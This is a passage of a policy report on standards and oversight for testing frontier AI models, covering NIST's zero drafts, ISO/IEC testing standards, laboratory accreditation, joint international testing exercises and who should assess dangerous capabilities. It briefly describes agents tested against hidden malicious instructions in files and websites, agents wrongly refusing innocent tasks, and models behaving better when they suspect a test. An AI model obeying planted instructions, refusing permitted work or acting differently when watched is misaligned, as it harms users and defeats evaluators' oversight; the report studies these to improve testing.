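Testers can estimate s by running the test on models they know to be dangerous, including some they have trained to misbehave. AISI similarly checked its cheating-detection software by counting how many cheating attempts the software missed out of those its staff had identified by hand. It still treats the rates it detects as minimums. The method is limited because a problem someone has planted or already found may be easier to detect than one nobody knows about.

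If a model fails all 87 attempts to break into the practice networks in the earlier cyber specification, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that this version, with those tools and that much effort, is below the 3.4% threshold on such networks, provided it was trying. The result doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, that it would fail with better tools, that the next version will fail too, or that it will behave well in ordinary work. A single success would prove that the model can break in, as long as the testers had ruled out a leaked solution or a fault in the network.

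## Writing a consensus standard

A buyer can compare test reports from two laboratories only if both used the same definitions and disclosed the same details, such as how many attempts they made. NIST's guidelines encourage this, but a laboratory can depart from them without telling anyone. In a consensus standard, companies, governments and researchers agree on some of these choices in advance. This usually takes years, and NIST controls only the first part of the process.

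### What makes a standard a consensus standard

US policy on this is in Circular A-119, a set of instructions to federal agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB (2016) revised the circular that January, for the first time since 1998. The text, OMB's *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, defines these standards by how people write them. A standards body's process needs five attributes:

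- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the process works.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
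- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: participants reach general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity", after a fair hearing of objections.

Suppose a committee wants every hacking test to include at least 87 attempts, and one developer objects that this costs too much. The committee has to consider the objection but can adopt the requirement anyway. The developer can appeal if the committee gave it no time to read the draft, but not merely because it lost the technical argument, since the circular guarantees appeals only on procedure. The circular also doesn't specify what share of votes amounts to general agreement, so each body sets its own rule.

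Test methods, sampling procedures, definitions and management practices can be standards under the circular, but professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics can't. If a standard includes patented technology, the body also needs a policy under which the owners license it free or on reasonable terms. Without one, a company could help write a standard test and then charge whatever it liked to anyone who ran it.

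### Why agencies have to prefer consensus standards

Congress codified the circular's preference in section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and added reporting duties, according to OMB's *Federal Use of Standards*. When agencies buy goods or regulate, they must use voluntary consensus standards instead of "government-unique standards", which the government develops for its own use, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government-unique standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST.

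The government saves the cost of writing its own standards, pays less for what it buys and can draw on private expertise. That expertise is especially valuable for AI, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Federal law also forbids agencies from using standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign trade, and an American test that no other country recognised could become such an obstacle.

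The exception for impractical standards is wide, covering any standard that would be ineffective, fail to meet the agency's needs, or be less useful than another. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency can write its own, use one from elsewhere, or ask a standards body to develop one. The 1995 Act therefore doesn't prevent the government from designing its own tests of frontier models before the standards bodies finish their work.

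The preference will matter more once a standard exists. Suppose ISO published a lenient standard for testing hacking ability, and an American agency wanted a stricter test in its contracts. The agency could still require one, but it would have to give its reasons in writing, and suppliers could cite the ISO standard against it. Companies therefore have reason to care what a standard says even when it is voluntary.

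### From a NIST topic to an international vote

NIST says it started its zero drafts pilot because people wanted AI standards quickly and also wanted a wider range of people to help write them. Those requests are hard to meet together, so NIST gathers opinions and writes a thorough draft before the formal process begins. The full route to a testing standard has seven steps.

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which to take up. It offered four and chose two, testing and documentation. It set aside methods for handling AI-generated content and a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system.
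2. NIST publishes an outline and invites comments. People can send them by email, or an organisation can hold a listening session for NIST.
3. NIST writes a full draft and revises it after further comments.
4. NIST submits the draft to INCITS/AI, a committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
5. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the draft as a new project to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. This subcommittee, SC 42 for short, writes AI standards for use across industries. It belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
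6. If SC 42 accepts the project, its experts revise the text and circulate a committee draft until they reach consensus.
7. National standards bodies vote. At least 75% of those casting a vote must approve the draft, and a final version then needs the same majority in a confirmation vote, as ISO (2025) describes. ISO and IEC then publish the standard.

NIST's control ends at the fourth step. After that, according to NIST's *Outline* (2025), the agency will have "no greater influence" than a typical contributor to a national body. INCITS/AI could decline to propose the draft, SC 42 could turn it down, and a committee that accepts it can rewrite it. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document afterwards.

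Each country has one vote, so the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would count the same as Singapore. If 35 national bodies voted, 27 would have to approve, so nine could block the standard. Many of SC 42's documents on testing are technical specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still in development. These need only a two-thirds majority within the committee, not a vote of the whole membership.

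Even the name of the technology may cause trouble. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that federal agencies have been under orders to write "super intelligence" since September 2026, though some still write "AI". NIST's November draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, already has "SI" in its title. But NIST wants the definitions in its testing standard to match existing ISO/IEC ones as closely as possible, and those use "artificial intelligence". Developers generally use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. If NIST used the new name in its draft of the testing standard, SC 42 would probably change it back to "artificial intelligence".

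### How far the drafts have come

NIST announced the pilot in March 2025 and published an outline on testing that July and one on documentation in September. The first full draft appeared at the end of July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) lists the facts that a developer should or could publish about a model or dataset. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, says in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) that the templates should make such documents easier to compare and give small organisations a starting point. NIST took comments until 16 September for the next revision, which may be the last before it submits the text.

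The testing draft is further behind. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, a year after the outline, still listed no draft text. Digital Policy Alert's tracker *National Institute of Standards and Technology standard on AI testing* listed the status as "processing consultation", unchanged since comments closed in September 2025.

Work has continued out of public view. In his 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz says that his group at NIST was turning the outlines and comments into concrete text. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in May 2026 NIST reorganised its consortium of outside organisations into six task groups and assigned the testing draft to one of them. Members of that group can presumably influence the text before the public sees it. This helps NIST get expert advice but does less for the wider participation the pilot promised.

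NIST has been quicker when it hasn't needed anyone else's agreement. It published a complete draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework under its own name in August 2026, and the draft on uplift followed in November.

ISO standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. If NIST submitted its testing draft in early 2027 and SC 42 took the usual time, the standard would appear in 2030. Models change much faster. About eight months after a model first completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, AISI reported that models had broken into the much harder Zero Energy.

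NIST hopes to shorten the formal stage by giving SC 42 a well-advanced draft. But if a zero draft takes sixteen months or more to prepare and saves the committee a year, the standard will arrive later than if NIST had gone straight to SC 42. It might still be a better standard, because more people would have shaped it. Nobody can judge whether the approach is worthwhile until SC 42 has taken up a zero draft and finished work on it.

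### A framework or specific test methods

A standard can prescribe testing methods, such as a specific benchmark and number of attempts, or a process by which each organisation chooses its own. NIST chose a general framework that prescribes a process for its testing standard, because it thinks AI and the methods for testing it are changing too fast for technical detail. It plans to put most methods in an appendix, which it says will be incomplete.

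Under the proposed framework, an organisation would first set objectives, with advice from people who have a stake in the system. It would turn these into requirements, work out which of them can be assessed, and choose methods that suit its budget. It would give its assessors enough resources and independence. Its report would explain what the assessors could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they preferred one objective to another.

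This approach has advantages. A benchmark that a committee chose in 2027 could be useless by 2030 because models had solved it or developers had trained on it. The same framework can also apply to a spam filter and a frontier model, which share few useful tests. A standard full of methods might also have repeated work that SC 42 was already doing, and NIST adjusted its topics to avoid such duplication.

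But a company could follow every step of the framework and learn very little about whether its model is dangerous. It could choose easy objectives, test the model against them carefully and report the results honestly. The standard would give a buyer some assurance that the company had worked methodically, but it wouldn't show that the model could resist an attack.

This could also make the standard less useful to the government. OMB tells agencies to consider whether they could enforce a standard and how clear and detailed it is, since it may contain "too much detail as well as too little". OMB also encourages standards that state the result a product must achieve and let the maker decide how to achieve it. NIST's framework wouldn't require any particular result. An agency that needed a pass mark could reasonably decide that the framework was impractical for its purpose and write its own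 test.

It would be better to standardise the parts of testing that change slowly. A standard could require every report on a dangerous capability to give the exact version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the budget for each attempt and a 95% interval. These requirements would outlast any benchmark because they would apply whatever tasks the testers used. The tasks could go in a separate list that specialists update every few months. In its outline, NIST asks for reports to explain how uncertain their results are, but the committee would have to add the specific requirements.

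### What the commenters wanted

The business groups that praised NIST for not being prescriptive also asked for much more content. TechNet wants the main text to treat red-teaming as "a core, rather than optional, step for high-risk systems", instead of leaving it to the appendix. It also wants a section on AI agents, continued monitoring after release, and checks on where a model and its training data came from.

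Two of TechNet's other requests would make the standard more specific about methods. One is a library of mathematically defined measures for qualities such as fairness, robustness and privacy, so that companies can't just call a model "robust". Companies would choose the measures that suit their circumstances, so the library would make their reports clearer without requiring any particular measurement. The other is a scale for ranking flaws by severity, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for ordinary software. The request on red-teaming goes further than the library, because it would add a mandatory step for developers of high-risk systems.

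Richards makes eight requests in the US Chamber of Commerce's letter, and all eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date. Both groups ask for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that the defenders can fix what the attackers find, and both recommend the same two catalogues of security threats. The groups may have coordinated, or their members may share concerns. Either way, NIST should be careful about counting the letters as two independent opinions.

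Hugging Face is more concerned with whether tests measure what they are meant to. It wants the standard to explain validity and reliability, require audits for leaked test questions, and specify when evaluators should retire a benchmark that has become too easy. It cites an analysis in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources, and performance fell by 15% once the leakage was removed. It also asks for shared tools that organisations with small budgets can use, and wants evaluation teams to include people whom a system affects. NIST's framework leaves the choice of objectives to the organisation, so including them could change what gets tested.

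Hugging Face has a business interest as well. It suggests testing the framework on existing platforms "such as Hugging Face community infrastructure" and basing the documentation on model cards, a format common on its site. The suggestions can still be good, since a trial would show which parts of the framework confuse people before a committee votes on it. But NIST should run trials on other platforms too.

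A standard can combine some of these requests. For example, it can require red-teaming for high-risk systems and also require testers to check for leaked questions. Deciding how many requests to make mandatory is harder, because each requirement adds work for small companies as well as large ones.

### The ISO/IEC standards on AI testing

SC 42 has been writing its own series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, while NIST prepares its draft. The series began with ordinary software testing. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025), a catalogue entry for the part published that November, describes that part as requirements and guidance for applying an older software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. The new document explains how to use techniques the older series already covers on AI. This gives software testers a familiar place to start, but a general-purpose model often lacks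 the kind of specification they would usually check ordinary software against.

Part 3 covers verification and validation, and was in final draft in 2026. It gives guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation across a system's life, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2* (2026). This overlaps with NIST's outline. NIST says its framework should give organisations a setting for applying such documents, so the two could work together, but SC 42's members will want to know what NIST's framework adds.

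Part 7 is about red-teaming. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, it will define terms and give guidance on identifying risks and ways of attacking a system, planning and carrying out an assessment, and reporting the findings. It is meant to apply to every type of AI system. SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and in August 2026 DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, the German institute's entry, still listed it as newly approved. The commenters who want red-teaming in NIST's main text could get much of what they asked for if the framework simply required developers of high-risk systems to follow Part 7, once it exists.

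Singapore proposed Part 8, on generative AI, and hosted SC 42's meeting in April 2026. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reported that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were expected to attend. Part 8 covers systems that take a written prompt and answer in text. It explains how to assess their quality, including safety, with methods such as red-teaming, and how to interpret and record the results. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but ISO still listed Part 8 at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project.

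Part 8 builds on Part 7, the red-teaming document, so a delay to Part 7 could also delay Part 8. Part 8's scope is also narrow for 2026, since it covers text-to-text systems. An agent that breaks into a network uses tools and runs commands, and a text-to-text standard may offer little help in testing one. Neither part's scope mentions elicitation or evaluation awareness, though poor elicitation and evaluation awareness are two of the main reasons a test can miss a dangerous ability. The experts could still address both in the text.

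SC 42 also has a standard for measuring performance, ISO/IEC 4213. The existing version covers how to assess how well machine-learning systems sort things into categories. In June 2026 ISO listed a draft that extends it to predicting numbers, grouping similar items and making recommendations. Such measurements suit a bank's fraud detector or a shop's recommendation engine, but they don't address the executive orders' questions about weapons and hacking.

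Anyone can read NIST's drafts for free, but DIN's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) lists Part 2 alone at €182 or more. A large developer can easily afford that, but it is a nuisance for a student, charity or small company that needs several parts and wants to check whether they apply before buying them.

### Do the largest companies dominate?

Anyone can join an open committee in principle, but the work takes a lot of time. A large company can pay several experts to attend meetings, read every draft and write replies for years, while a charity may be able to send only one person to one meeting. OMB tells agencies to consider whether fees and ways of taking part have kept out small companies, public interest groups or the general public.

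The danger is greater when a standard covers testing, because the companies under test may help decide how hard the test is. Competition Policy International (2019) describes an antitrust suit that NSS, a testing firm, brought against AMTSO, a body that sets standards for testing anti-malware software. AMTSO's principal members included Symantec, a maker of such software. AMTSO's side argued that a 2004 law protected it from automatic liability, under which a court condemns an agreement without weighing its benefits.

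In June 2019 the Justice Department urged the court not to dismiss those claims. The 2004 law protects only bodies whose procedures have the same five attributes as in OMB's circular, and the department said it was an open question of fact whether AMTSO qualified. On that reading, an organization can't get the law's protection just by calling itself a standards body. The department did not find that software makers had captured AMTSO.

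No comparable case is publicly known in SC 42, although companies clearly take part in its work. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, is contributing to Part 8, which covers what makes a benchmark useful. It also reports that Part 3 cites its benchmarks as examples. The consortium has relevant experience, and citing a benchmark as an example doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Still, the committee should have people who don't produce benchmarks for the industry review those passages too.

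The voting rules strongly protect against one company forcing through a standard that most countries dislike. A company that filled the American committee with its staff would still control only one national vote, and if 35 countries voted, it would need 26 more to pass a standard. The rules protect much less against companies that want to keep a strict requirement out, because those companies would need only nine of the 35 votes, and a multinational company may have employees on several national committees.

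Much of the influence over a standard also comes before any vote. Whoever writes the first draft decides what everyone else will argue about, and a tired committee may accept a paragraph that nobody present objects to. Zero drafts let more people influence the text at this stage, because NIST writes the first version and anyone can comment without paying a fee or travelling. This advantage may not last, since the people who emailed NIST in 2025 may not be present when SC 42 changes the text.

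The objection is therefore mostly right about drafting and less convincing about votes. Keeping companies out would be a mistake, because a committee without them could easily write tests that don't work on real models. Governments would do better to pay for independent experts to attend throughout. NIST could also keep its last zero draft online beside a list of what SC 42 changed, which would make it much easier to notice if a requirement had disappeared.

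### Do engineers end up deciding questions of value?

Committees of technical experts can also decide matters on which they have no special authority. OMB's exclusion of ethical codes doesn't prevent this, because a test method can contain a value judgement. If Part 8 specifies how to assess safety, somebody has to decide which answers count as unsafe. A frank answer about drugs might protect one reader and encourage another, and countries disagree about which concern should come first.

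TechNet's severity scale would raise the same problem. Suppose one flaw in a government chatbot exposes the medical records of ten people, and another wrongly delays benefits for a thousand people by a week. Testers can count the people and the days, but they can't measure which flaw is worse, so rating the first "critical" and the second "medium" would be a moral judgement presented as a technical score. The software rating system TechNet uses as its model avoids some of this difficulty because it mainly rates how an attacker could exploit a flaw and what the flaw would do to a computer system.

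NIST's framework leaves each organisation to define its own objectives, which keeps SC 42 from imposing one answer on every country. But that organisation may be the company selling the product, and the people who bear the risk could have even less say than they would in a committee. The outline's call for advice from "interested parties" helps a little, though it doesn't oblige the company to follow it.

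Under OMB's circular, mainly empirical standards for terms, units and methods of measurement ordinarily need less scrutiny from agencies than standards that contain less objective factors. An agency could therefore adopt a committee's method for calculating a margin of error without much debate, but examine the committee's definition of harm closely and replace it if necessary.

The division between measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable isn't perfect, because measurement involves choices too. A committee that decides to measure average performance instead of the worst result in a hundred attempts has already favoured some users over others. It should explain such choices in the standard so that officials can disagree with them. Committees are well placed to say how many attempts it takes to establish that a model breaks into a water utility less than 3.4% of the time, but people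 accountable to local residents should decide whether that rate is low enough.

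## Checking the testers and certifying the tested

A standard might require a laboratory to have a model try 87 times to break into a practice network. A buyer who reads that the model failed all 87 times still has to trust that the laboratory ran every attempt, used the right version of the model and gave it working tools. Older industries deal with this through a chain of checks. A standard sets requirements, a laboratory tests against them, a certifier attests that a product or company meets them, and an accreditation body checks that the laboratory and the certifier are competent and impartial.

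*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, explains how this chain, known as conformity assessment, applies to AI. Both work for DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body. A supplier or a customer can check a product, but under the ISO/IEC rules only an independent, accredited body can certify it. Accreditation also helps trade, because countries that recognise each other's accreditation can accept each other's results without repeating the checks.

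The chain already exists for one AI standard. BSI (2025), a British certifier, announced that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. A customer who sees one of these certificates is relying on BSI's auditors and on the accreditation service's checks of BSI, but neither can make up for weak requirements in a standard.

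### What an accredited laboratory has to show

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. In the United States, NIST assesses laboratories against it through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). According to NIST's *Accreditation*, the requirements cover a laboratory's quality system, staff, premises, test methods, equipment, traceability of measurements, sampling, handling of test items, and reports.

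A laboratory applies for accreditation and pays a fee. Assessors visit, and the laboratory has to correct any faults they find. It also takes part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser typically gives several laboratories the same item and compares their results. If the laboratory passes, NIST issues a certificate and a list of the specific tests the accreditation covers. The laboratory has to renew its accreditation every year (NIST, *Accreditation vs. Certification*, 2010). Manufacturers' own laboratories can apply, so an accredited laboratory may belong to the company whose products it tests. NIST also stresses that accreditation is "solely a finding of laboratory competence" and doesn't guarantee any test result.

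No AI evaluator can get this accreditation for its AI tests yet. NIST's *General Application for New Laboratories* (2026) lists 19 programmes, including carpets, voting systems and biometrics, but none for AI evaluation. NIST creates programmes in response to requests and demonstrated need, so an agency could ask for one, but staffing it might be harder. In March 2026 NIST stopped accepting new applications from laboratories that test cryptographic products, because the government lacked the resources to assess them promptly. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) gives no date for resuming. A new AI programme could easily run into the same problem, since it has affected even cryptographic testing, which has settled standards and years of practice.

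An AI laboratory could already meet many of the requirements. It can train its staff, record which version of a model it tested, check that its practice networks work, protect its logs and report a margin of error. Traceability is much harder. A laboratory that weighs things can link its scales, through a series of comparisons, to the international definition of the kilogram. NPL's *National metrology institutes in artificial intelligence machine learning* describes how national measurement institutes maintain such links at stated levels of uncertainty. Hacking ability has no unit, so a laboratory can trace how many seconds an attack took but not the model's skill at attacking.

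Kuch and Kirmes suggest that laboratories may need synthetic reference datasets. A fixed open-weight model could serve a similar purpose. If every laboratory tested the same model each month, a sudden change in one laboratory's score would show that something in its set-up had changed. This would make results more consistent between laboratories, though they could all still be measuring the wrong thing.

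Repeatability is also difficult, because a model can behave differently each time. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes treating a result as reproducible if it stays within limits the tester has declared. Those limits have to allow for chance. If a model succeeds half the time and two laboratories each make 200 independent attempts, their scores can easily differ by almost ten points. To reduce that difference to two points, each laboratory would need about 4,800 attempts. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so at that price each laboratory would spend about $800,000. Laboratories testing long cyber attacks will therefore have to accept wide limits.

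Accreditors also need a way to test evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, recommend borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories analyse samples as a test of their skill. Where possible, organisers would mix the test cases into ordinary work so that evaluators couldn't recognise them. Evaluators might otherwise do better work when they know they are being tested, just as some models behave better when they suspect a test. Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators exist yet.

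### Certifying a company or certifying a model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The standard applies to organisations that provide or use AI products. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the standard's subjects as organisational context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement.

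Suppose the supplier of the water utility's assistant has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditors should have found that somebody is responsible for the risks and that the company reviews its performance and corrects problems. But they need not have tested the assistant on a single software notice. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes the general point that an audit of an organisation need not cover a particular product's untested behaviour.

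The certificate therefore doesn't show that the assistant ranks flaws correctly, that an attacker can't manipulate it, or that the next version will work as well. For a frontier developer, it doesn't show that a model is below any threshold for dangerous capabilities. A company could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that is very good at hacking.

Kuch and Kirmes give these certificates more weight. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a complex model's behaviour, but that a management system can control its conditions of use, its inputs and, to some degree, its outputs. They call certification of such systems the "only trust anchor available" for these models. This is a good argument for an assistant that does one job in one control room, but a much weaker one for an open-weight model, because its developer can't control what people do with it after they download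 it.

To certify the assistant itself, a certifier would follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, which covers products. It could combine laboratory tests, inspections and audits, then keep checking the product after issuing the certificate. Kuch and Kirmes believe these general procedures already suit AI, but they find a lack of detailed schemes for particular uses and of agreed measurements and thresholds, such as how robust a model must be and how to test its robustness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise finds no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems.

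Companies can already buy technical tests of language models they have adapted. BSI sells these separately from its ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* advertises them as a way to "prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted", but no set of tests can prove that. A buyer should ask for the criteria and the results as well as the tester's name.

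### Do different laboratories get the same result?

The best evidence comes from joint exercises by government AI institutes. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading comprehension that included unanswerable questions:

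| Institute | GSM8K (mathematics), accuracy | SQuAD2.0 (reading), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. When the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. Before the correction, Singapore's results showed nearly three times as many mistakes as the model really made.

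The reading scores differed by 9.4 points because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts and the Americans had spent more time optimising theirs. The gap was almost 19 times the standard error, so chance can't explain it. A laboratory's margin of error doesn't account for choices that another laboratory might reasonably make differently, so readers can't rely on the printed margins when comparing two laboratories' scores unless both used the same procedure.

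Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Eight countries and the European Commission, but not the United States, took part in the third exercise, which was about agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

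The first part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained hidden malicious instructions, or a careless agent could send private data to the wrong person. The testers used simulated tools so that no agent could do real damage.

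The larger, closed-weight model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model did so in 14% to 35%. These rates don't measure safety alone, because the scoring also counted it as a failure when an agent refused an innocent task or couldn't complete certain ambiguous ones. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once.

Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, so this part shows little about whether institutes working separately would get the same scores, but more about grading. People and two AI judges assessed what the agents had done. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient, partly because they missed details. One recorded that an agent had started a task but classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

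The people sometimes disagreed too. They weren't sure, for example, whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some readily marked difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others insisted on a pass or a fail. Two accredited laboratories could run the same model in the same way and still give it different safety scores, unless a standard had already specified how to score such cases.

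In the second part, the UK institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on hacking, using 40 tasks from one benchmark and 79 from another. They agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings. To their surprise, most settings made little difference. Neither changing the prompt nor removing individual tools had a significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

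This suggests that laboratories don't have to match every setting. But they still need to repeat each task, because on about half of the tasks in the easier benchmark, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five might be a reasonable minimum for similar tests.

Together, the three exercises suggest that laboratories can nearly agree on questions with one right answer if they share their code, but need common grading rules before they can agree about an agent's conduct. None of the exercises tested whether laboratories would agree if they had to keep their methods secret from each other.

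### Who checks the threshold under Executive Order 14409?

No outside laboratory can repeat the classified benchmark test under Executive Order 14409. Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticises this arrangement in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. The NSA helps to set the threshold, and its director then decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is poor or the NSA applies it inconsistently, nobody outside the process could notice.

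IAPS, a policy institute, points out that other agencies also help set the threshold and that the director must consult several officials before designating a model. But consultation doesn't give any of them a veto. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this process with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes some criteria and keeps records that courts can eventually review.

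Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, which are typically run by universities or non-profits and work mainly for the agencies that sponsor them. She names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already do classified work, and AI developers don't fund them.

The full memo, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, sets out how this would work. The same agencies as now would write the benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the defence department would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would test the model in an isolated environment, keep full logs and send a classified report. For each benchmark, it would report whether the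 model exceeded the threshold or not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the decision.

The "undetermined" category is a good idea because a centre that had seen one success in ten attempts could say that it needed more attempts, instead of choosing between two verdicts that the evidence didn't support.

Liu estimates that the scheme would cost $30–75 million in its first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of what Congress allows the defence department to buy from such centres. The government would get perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. Liu calls the staffing estimate very general and hypothetical, because the defence department doesn't publish the figures she would need for a better one.

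One objection is that CAISI could do the work instead. Liu replies that CAISI has too little money to test enough models within 30 days, and that national security agencies want to keep control. The first reply isn't very convincing, because the scheme's first year would cost two to five times CAISI's 2026 budget, and Congress could equally well spend that money on expanding CAISI. The second is a fair description of the politics. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests a compromise in which the Commerce Department would sponsor its own new research centre.

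Another objection is that Congress's auditors have raised problems with the centres, including weak oversight, contracts without competition and a tendency to take on work outside their mission. Liu answers that these are problems of cost and management that don't much reduce the centres' technical ability. But she is also proposing the centres for their independence, and oversight matters for that. The NSA is part of the defence department, which would pay for the tests and assign them. Liu concedes that the centres aren't perfectly insulated.

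The proposal also gives nobody the job of checking the benchmark that the centres would use to test models. If the benchmark left out an important kind of attack, even an independent centre would miss it. The defence department could fix this by asking a second centre to review the questions, the scoring and the threshold before anyone used them. That review could remain classified.

Liu's other proposal is for NIST to take public comments and then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive covered models before the public. The order doesn't specify who qualifies. A partner might have to show that it does important work for critical infrastructure, can keep the model secure, will log its use and would bring a public benefit in proportion to its commercial advantage. Being a developer's customer would not be enough. Liu estimates the cost at $2.5 million initially, then less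 than $1 million a year.

One precedent is the partnership with industry that CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for membership. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisers later told it to explain how others could join. Publishing criteria would take little effort and wouldn't reveal anything about the benchmark, so this is the easier of the two proposals to defend. A small water utility could then at least find out how to qualify.

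### Choosing an assessor

Each possible assessor has different abilities and a different reason to get the answer wrong.

| Assessor | Main advantage | Main conflict or weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can use classified knowledge and sells no models | Political pressure, and sometimes control of the threshold too | Separate the testing from the decision |
| Funded research centre | Has secure facilities and takes no money from developers | Depends on the agency that sponsors it | Have a second centre review the benchmark |
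| Private auditor paid by the developer | Can specialise and add staff as demand grows | Wants the developer's repeat business | Let someone else choose the auditor |
| Developer | Knows the model best and can test it continually | Wants to release it | Have outsiders repeat some tests |

Private auditing is growing quickly. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Evaluators inside a company can see much more than those who only send questions to a finished model. But the company decides whom to let in, and there have already been disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

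Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that didn't reflect the risk. Auditors know that an AI developer free to choose among them can also go elsewhere for a better result.

Kalkar and Chowdhury's remedy is to make companies pay into a fund whose administrator would choose the auditor. Auditors also couldn't sell a company advice on fixing the problems they found. Part of this has precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of medicines since 1992. Kalkar and Chowdhury work for Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company, so they have an interest in a larger market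 for independent evaluation. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and a fund would remove the clearest incentive for auditors to be lenient.

Changing who pays evaluators wouldn't remove every incentive to be lenient. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and many of them share social circles and ideas about risk with developers' staff. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later may go easy on it no matter who pays for the evaluation.

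A funded research centre seems the best choice for testing cyber capability, provided that someone also reviews the benchmark. The work requires security clearances, and the centre doesn't need the developer's business. Classified knowledge adds little to tests of most commercial products, and auditors paid from a common fund could test far more systems than a government laboratory could.

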